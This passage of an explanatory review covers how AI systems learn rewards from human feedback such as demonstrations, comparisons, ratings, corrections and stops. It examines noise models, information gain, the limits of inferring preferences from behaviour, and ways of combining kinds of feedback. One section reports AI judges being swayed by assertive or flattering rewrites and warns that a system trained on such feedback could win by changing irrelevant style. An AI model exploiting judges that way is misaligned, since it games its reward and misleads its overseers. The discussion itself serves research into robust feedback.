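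In other ways, the method made both kinds look better than they should. The researchers kept a correction only if it earned more true reward than the original behaviour, so a clean correction was never worse than the behaviour it replaced. The experts also controlled the simulated robot directly, so the experiment left out the awkward controls and half-finished pushes that caused much of the trouble with real demonstrations and corrections.

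### Where the results conflict

The two larger simulations seem to disagree about demonstrations. Demonstrations were among the kinds of feedback least affected by noise in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, but they did the most damage in *MAVRL*. Much of this difference comes from how the simulations were designed. The learner in the first had 10,000 blurred recordings of experts and always counted them as better than random behaviour, while the learner in *MAVRL* had a single, nearly random demonstration and treated it as almost perfect.

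Ratings show the reverse pattern, losing more correlation than most kinds in the first study but the fewest points in the second. The first learner fitted the raw scores, whereas the second used the ordered logit model, which allows for uneven steps between scores. The first study also measured correlation and the second performance, and the two need not change together.

In both Ghosal and colleagues' study and *MAVRL*, a learner that overestimated the reliability of demonstrations did badly. In all three studies, the results also depended on the task. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, for example, descriptions generally led to the best performance with clean feedback, but demonstrations did better for a simulated swimming robot. No kind of feedback was the most robust across all the tasks and errors in the three studies.

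### What happens with real people?

In Ghosal and colleagues' study, seven participants each gave 25 demonstrations and then answered 25 comparisons, with the reward for each colour shown on the screen. During demonstrations, the game ran at six steps per second, and the player kept moving if the participant didn't press a key in time. During comparisons, participants had unlimited time, and the screen showed how long the player had spent on each colour in each route.

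Estimating β from a participant's other tasks lowered regret for demonstrations (p = 0.02) but made no clear difference for comparisons (p = 0.34), because people answered those almost perfectly. The researchers had made demonstrations hard on purpose, so the study shows that a learner needs a lower β when the controls are bad, not that people are generally worse at demonstrations. Everyone also did the demonstrations first, so they had more practice by the time they reached the comparisons. The reported error bars cover 35 trials from only seven people, so the evidence is weaker than 35 independent trials would provide.

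Larger tests of scores and comparisons have been run with people, but they rely on the errors people make and don't corrupt the feedback deliberately. For *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) produced three versions of each piece of AI-written work on 30 legal tasks, each at a different level of quality, and asked practising attorneys to assess them. The attorneys gave 1,539 scores using detailed lists of criteria and made 1,530 comparisons.

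| | Comparisons | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Single judgements in line with the intended quality | 67% | 54% |
| Rank correlation with the intended order, per task | 0.91 | 0.15 |

Comparisons also took less than half the time. The gap is much wider in the second row because combining judgements removes noise. If the attorneys spread their comparisons evenly, each pair of versions received about 17. A majority of 17 independent judgements is right about 93 per cent of the time if each judgement is 67 per cent accurate, but only about 64 per cent of the time if each is 54 per cent accurate. However, the scores came from a checklist, so the study does not test a simple overall rating.

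People also agree more when they compare items than when they score them. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), which collected aesthetic judgements, each annotator's ranking correlated with the group's at 0.78 to 0.92 when they compared pairs, and at 0.71 to 0.87 when they scored items one at a time. Annotators' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65. One annotator gave the highest or lowest possible score 10 per cent of the time, and another did so 81 per cent of the time. Higher agreement doesn't show that comparisons are more accurate, because annotators can share a bias.

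Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) found the opposite in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, where they introduced a bias deliberately. They recorded which of two answers a language model preferred, then rewrote the losing answer to be more assertive, wordier or more flattering. The model changed its preference about 35 per cent of the time when it compared the answers, but only 9 per cent of the time when it scored them separately from 1 to 7.

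In a second test, both answers followed all the instructions equally well and differed only in style. The judges gave them identical scores in 85 to 93 per cent of cases. When they compared the two answers directly, they called a tie in only 2 to 7 per cent.

A low rate of changed verdicts isn't enough to make scores better, because a judge that gave every answer a 6 would never change a verdict. Tripathi and colleagues did not measure whether the verdicts in their first test were correct, and their judges were four open models much weaker than today's best.

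The results for the attorneys and the AI judges are compatible if comparing two answers makes a judge more sensitive to any difference between them. That sensitivity helped the attorneys because Yang and colleagues showed them versions that differed in quality, but it harmed the AI judges' decisions because Tripathi and colleagues changed only the style. If this explanation is right, comparisons are the better choice when errors are mostly noise and the two answers differ mainly in quality. Scores may be safer when a system can win by changing something irrelevant, which is a real danger once the system trains on the feedback.

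Comparisons can also suffer from order bias, which separate scores avoid. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) found that AI judges favoured whichever answer came first by 8.6 points on average, and by as much as 25 points for one system. That average was larger than the typical difference between systems that such tests try to detect. An engineer can cancel this bias by asking for every comparison in both orders. A judge's preference for assertive answers is harder to remove, because an answer keeps its tone in either position.

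## How should a learner choose or mix kinds when it doubts its human model?

Seeing two answers side by side made the attorneys more accurate but made the AI judges easier to mislead. Most kinds of feedback involve a similar trade-off. The more a learner can infer from a piece of feedback, the more that inference usually depends on an assumption about the person who gave it.

In an example from Chan and colleagues, an optimist risks falling into a hole to reach the more valuable of two prizes. A learner can tell from this which prize the optimist prefers, but only if it knows about the optimism.

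### Which kind teaches the most?

Ghosal and colleagues compared kinds of feedback by their expected information gain, which is how much a piece of feedback should reduce the learner's uncertainty on average:

information gain = H before − average H after, where H = −Σ P(r) · log₂ P(r)

H is the learner's uncertainty about the reward function, in bits. H is 2 when the learner considers four reward functions equally likely, and 1 when it has narrowed them down to two.

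Researchers gave simulated people the same β for demonstrations, comparisons and stops. Demonstrations were the most informative when β was high, but comparisons were more informative when β was low. This surprised the researchers, because someone giving a demonstration chooses from far more options. Their explanation is that many of those options reveal very little.

A simplified version of their example shows how this works. A hotel guest wants one change to the room, making it brighter, dimmer, warmer or cooler. The lighting and the heating each have a dial, which the guest can turn all the way up, all the way down, or slightly, to any of nine settings in each direction. Turning the right dial fully in the right direction gains 1 point, and a slight turn gains 0.1. Turning it the wrong way loses the same amounts, and turning the other dial doesn't affect the score. In a demonstration,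 the guest makes any one of these 40 adjustments. In a comparison, the guest chooses between the brightest and dimmest settings.

| β | Demonstrations that are slight turns | Information from a demonstration | Information from the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 89% | 0.01 bits | 0.08 bits |
| 1 | 88% | 0.04 bits | 0.24 bits |
| 5 | 20% | 1.5 bits | 0.5 bits |

A guest with a low β usually makes a slight turn because there are so many slight turns to choose from. These turns hardly favour any explanation, and the comparison leaves them out. At β = 5, the guest usually makes a full turn, which reveals which dial the guest cares about and in which direction. The learner can never get more than half a bit from the comparison, because half of all guests care about the heating and choose a light level at random. With ten dials, the limit would be a tenth of a bit, so comparisons work best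 when the learner already has some idea of what to ask about.

A learner that misjudges β may therefore ask for the wrong kind of feedback as well as misinterpret what it gets. In one simulation, people had a β of 0.1 for demonstrations, 1 for stops and 10 for comparisons. A learner that assumed a β of 1 for all three lost much of the benefit of choosing its questions. Ghosal and colleagues conclude that the common routine of starting with demonstrations and refining with comparisons is not a safe rule for everyone.

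The best kind also depends on how much feedback the learner can get. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* compared how much each kind narrows the range of possible reward functions in a small grid.

| Kind | Rank with five pieces of feedback | Rank with unlimited feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 1 | 3 |
| Comparisons | 2 | 1 |
| Corrections | 3 | 2 |
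| Stops | 4 | 4 |

A single demonstration rules out more reward functions than a single comparison, but comparisons can eventually cover pairs of options that demonstrations leave unranked. If someone always takes the coast road home, their demonstrations show that it is their favourite, but not whether they prefer the forest road or the motorway when the coast road is closed. Comparisons nearly caught up with demonstrations after 15 to 20 questions.

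The paper proves that unlimited comparisons narrow the range more than unlimited feedback of any of the other three kinds, unless the other kind already settles every comparison. A learner learns least from stops because each one only compares halting with continuing along the same path. But the choice of questions also matters. In a set of grids with lava, stops did better than randomly chosen comparisons, because they came just before the robot stepped into lava, while most random pairs of trajectories hardly differed in how much lava they crossed.

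Even unlimited feedback from a single environment can leave out things the learner needs to know. For example, feedback given in a bungalow can't show a robot how to behave on stairs. When the feedback was well chosen, a learner needed demonstrations from about five environments on average, or stops from about nine, to learn everything that the training environments could teach.

These rankings assume that the human model is right and the person never makes a mistake. A learner that makes this assumption discards every reward function that conflicts with an answer, so a single mistake can permanently rule out the true one. A careless demonstration is especially dangerous because the learner infers so much from it.

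### Can behaviour reveal the errors in the human model?

A learner that doubts its human model might try to work out the person's goals and biases together. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) shows why behaviour alone is not enough for this, even if the learner can predict everything the person will do.

An explanation of behaviour can be divided into a reward function and a planner, which is the process that turns what someone wants into what they do. If a student starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks and hands it in late, at least four explanations fit.

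| What the student wants | How the student plans |
|---|---|
| To finish on time | Underestimates how long work takes |
| Nothing in particular | Does the same thing whatever they want |
| To do exactly what they did | Perfectly |
| To avoid exactly what they did | Always chooses the worst action |

The second row shows that any reward function can fit any behaviour, because a planner can ignore the reward. More observations don't help, since that planner can include whatever the person does next.

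Preferring simple explanations does not rule out the last three, which are useless but always among the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. Any program that produces an explanation fitting the person's behaviour, including the true one, can also work out that behaviour. A few more lines turn the behaviour into one of the last three explanations, for example by giving a point for each action the person took. These three are therefore at most a few lines longer than the simplest explanation that fits.

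The true explanation is probably longer, because it has to describe each bias in detail, including, for example, why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This is an argument rather than a proof, because nobody has a complete description of human biases whose length could be measured.

A learner also can't use simplicity to distinguish a reward function from its opposite. Reversing both the reward function and the planner leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds almost nothing to the program's length. The learner could therefore conclude that people want the opposite of everything they try to do.

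The argument depends on the programming language, because someone could design one in which the true explanation is very short. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a language that can express basic operations briefly, as ordinary ones can. They conclude that a learner cannot rely on observation alone and must also assume something about what people want or how well they pursue it.

### What helps when learning biases from data?

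*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tested two such assumptions: that the learner knows what the person wants in some tasks, and that the person plans nearly perfectly. The methods based on these assumptions also assumed that people plan the same way in similar tasks.

The experiments used 12 kinds of simulated demonstrator in 14-by-14 grids. Six either planned perfectly or had a bias, such as short-sightedness or overconfidence, and the other six were noisy versions of these. A neural network learned how the demonstrators planned, and the learner then searched for rewards that would make the network reproduce their behaviour. The table shows how much reward the learner's results earned, as a percentage of the highest possible reward.

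| Model of the demonstrator | Without noise | With noise | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes perfect planning | 87 | 47 | 67 |
| Network that assumes Boltzmann-rational planning | 75 | 85 | 80 |
| Network that learns the bias from tasks with known rewards | 87 | 92 | 90 |
| Network that starts near perfect planning and then adjusts | 87 | 86 | 86 |
| Network that learns the bias without either aid | 3 | 3 | 3 |
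| Exact calculation that assumes near-perfect planning | 96 | 48 | 72 |

Either assumption was enough to make learning the bias worthwhile. With neither, the learner did little better than if it had known nothing, as one would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's argument.

Shah and colleagues were still pessimistic, because they concluded that the loss from the neural network's imperfect planning outweighed the benefit of learning the bias. With a perfect demonstrator, exact calculation earned 98 per cent of the highest possible reward, while the networks that learned the bias earned about 87 per cent. The full results are more favourable to learning. Exact calculation did well with biased demonstrators who made no random mistakes, but so badly with some noisy ones that its average was lower than that of either successful learning method.

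The experiment used 8,000 demonstrations, each showing what the demonstrator would do everywhere in a grid. In the version with known rewards, the learner already knew the reward function for 7,000 of them. Few people would supply that much practice data for a household robot.

### Calibration on a known reward

Calibration is a more modest use of the same idea. The engineer tells the person what each outcome is worth, asks for feedback based on those values and measures how reliable the feedback is. Only β is unknown, so the learner can choose the β that best predicts the answers. If someone picks the better of two options 80 times out of 100, and the options differ by one point, their β is log(80/20), or about 1.4.

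Calibration took little practice feedback in Ghosal and colleagues' simulations, but an engineer has to calibrate each kind of feedback separately, since someone who struggles with a joystick may have no trouble comparing two videos.

The β from the practice task also has to work for the real one. The best β was nearly the same for every reward function when people were short-sighted, but it varied when they were too optimistic or pessimistic, so a value from one task could be wrong for the next.

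This method requires people to act as if they wanted something they were told to want. That is easy when red squares are worth a point, but hard when they must pretend that a dull letter moves them. Ghosal and colleagues chose the method for its simplicity and say that it may be difficult to use in some settings. As an alternative, they suggest estimating β from ordinary feedback by averaging over the reward functions the person might have. That works only if the learner has other information about the size of the rewards, since rescaling them can compensate for a wrong β.

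Calibration can also fail to reveal that a person misunderstands the real task. The engineer explains the practice task in full, so someone who is wrong about the real task may still give perfect feedback on the practice one.

### Trusting one kind less

Lowering β makes a learner less likely to act on a few mistakes in the feedback. But when it combines several kinds, lowering every β equally doesn't change which kind influences it most.

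Suppose the learner is choosing between two opposite reward functions, A and B. One demonstrated move favours A and five comparisons favour B, and the options differ by one point each time.

| β for the demonstration | β for the comparisons | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 148 to 1 for A |
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 to 1 for A |
| 1 | 1 | 55 to 1 for B |

In the second row, the learner is less certain but still lets one move outweigh five comparisons. In the third, it has lowered β only for the demonstration. That is right if the person found the controls awkward, but if all five comparisons were wrong because the person couldn't see an error message, it lets the biased comparisons decide. To lower β selectively, the learner therefore needs some idea of which kind of feedback is unreliable.

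### Asking for a kind with different errors

A learner that doubts its human model does better to ask for feedback that is unlikely to repeat the suspected error. Merker and colleagues, for example, followed demonstrations with comparisons about features the person seemed to have neglected. Someone who loses track of one object while guiding a robot arm can still compare two finished routes that differ mainly in their distance from that object.

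If the learner adds comparisons but keeps everything it inferred from the demonstrations, it starts with the demonstrations' errors and spends its first questions correcting them. In simulations, discarding what the demonstrations implied about neglected features improved the results by 13 per cent after five questions and 11 per cent after ten.

Twelve people then tested the method by answering ten comparisons for each of two tasks. Discarding the doubtful conclusions significantly improved the learned reward function, and so did telling people which feature to look at (p < 0.001 for both). Doing both improved it by more than the sum of the separate gains. People also reported much less physical effort for comparisons than a separate group had reported for demonstrations (3.8 against 31.7 on a 0–100 scale), though the difference in overall workload could have been due to chance.

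In that study, the researchers told the robot which features the person had neglected. In the simulations, the robot had to work this out. When it got this wrong, it threw away good information from the demonstrations and did worse until the comparisons had replaced that information. Directing people's attention for too long can also make the results worse. When only one feature had been neglected, the results improved over the first few questions and then declined. The answers kept increasing that feature's weight, and because the method limits the overall size of the weights, the others shrank.

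### Combining everything in one estimate

A learner can also infer a single reward function from all its feedback. Mehta and Losey give the usual formula for demonstrations D, corrections C and comparisons Q:

P(r | D, C, Q) ∝ P(D | r) · P(C | r) · P(Q | r) · P(r)

Each kind of feedback has its own human model, and a reward function remains likely only if it explains all of the feedback reasonably well. In *MAVRL*'s tests, this let sound feedback make up for most kinds of bad feedback, but not for bad demonstrations.

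Inferring one reward function jointly from all the feedback works better than learning a separate function from each kind and averaging them, since the separate functions can have different scales. On *MAVRL*'s cliff grid, averaging scored 55 and joint inference from all four kinds scored 100. On its trap grid, the scores were 47 and 95.

In those results, the mixtures had more total feedback than any single kind. When the researchers kept the total fixed, mixtures matched or beat the best single kind in simulated control tasks such as balancing a pole. On the small grids, using only one informative kind was often better. Mixing is therefore most useful when each kind adds something the others lack and the learner can get enough of each.

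### When two kinds share a mistake

The multiplication in the formula also assumes that the kinds of feedback fail independently given the reward function, so an error in a demonstration doesn't make an error in a comparison more likely. This assumption can be false when the same person provides both.

Suppose an office robot is learning whether to water a plant, and its owner wrongly believes the plant is plastic. The owner skips the plant in a demonstration, prefers the video in which the robot skips it, gives that video a high rating and stops the robot when it approaches with water. All four kinds of feedback wrongly indicate that the robot should not water the plant.

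The size of the problem depends on how often people's errors have a common cause. In the table, the learner starts at even odds, and a demonstration and a comparison each point to the right answer 80 per cent of the time.

| | Errors are independent | Every error comes from misunderstanding the task |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the two disagree | 32% | 0% |
| Learner's confidence when they agree | 94% | 94% |
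| Chance that it is right when they agree | 94% | 80% |

When two kinds of feedback have independent errors, their agreement is good evidence and their disagreement is a useful warning. If they share the same errors, the second kind adds no information and only makes the learner overconfident. When five such kinds agree, a learner that treats their errors as independent becomes 99.9 per cent confident, but it is still right only 80 per cent of the time.

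Mixing kinds of feedback helps with errors specific to one kind, such as an awkward joystick, a late reaction or a personal rating scale, but not with a false belief that affects them all. The owner's written comment, "Don't water the plastic one," comes from the same false belief that the plant is plastic, but it states that belief, so a learner that can check whether the plant is real could discover the mistake. Another person might also know the plant is real, and its wilting leaves would be evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion.

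### Learning less when nothing fits

A learner can reduce the effect of feedback it can't explain well, as Bobu and colleagues' robot did with some pushes. This catches some errors in the human model, but a wrong model can also fit the feedback very well. In the plant example, the robot could explain everything the owner did by assuming that they didn't want the plant watered.

In Ghosal and colleagues' simulations, for example, such a check could have detected extreme optimism, because no reward function explained the demonstrations well, but not extreme short-sightedness, because many wrong ones did. An engineer should therefore also check whether the best reward function fits noticeably better than the others. This second check would show that the short-sighted person's demonstrations had taught the learner very little.

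### Acting while still in doubt

If doubts remain, the learner can keep several possible reward functions and choose an action that would be acceptable under all of them. Suppose a robot is 90 per cent sure that someone doesn't mind noise. Vacuuming now gains 4 points if they don't mind and loses 10 if they do, while waiting until they go out gains 2 points in either case. Vacuuming now gains 2.6 points on average, but a cautious robot would wait, giving up 0.6 points on average to avoid a 10 per cent chance of losing 10.

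Caution protects only against the possibilities the robot considers. If the person needs a clean floor before a guest arrives, waiting might lose 20 points, but a robot that considers only noise would still wait because waiting seems safe.

Considering every possible reward function would avoid that oversight but leave the robot with very little protection. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem that whatever the robot does, some reward function would make its regret at least half of the largest regret possible. For example, a robot may have to turn left or right without knowing which direction gains a point and which loses one. A wrong turn has a regret of 2 points. Tossing a coin reduces the average regret to 1 point whichever direction is right, and no other policy has a better worst case. To do better, the robot has to rule out some reward functions, which requires a human model.
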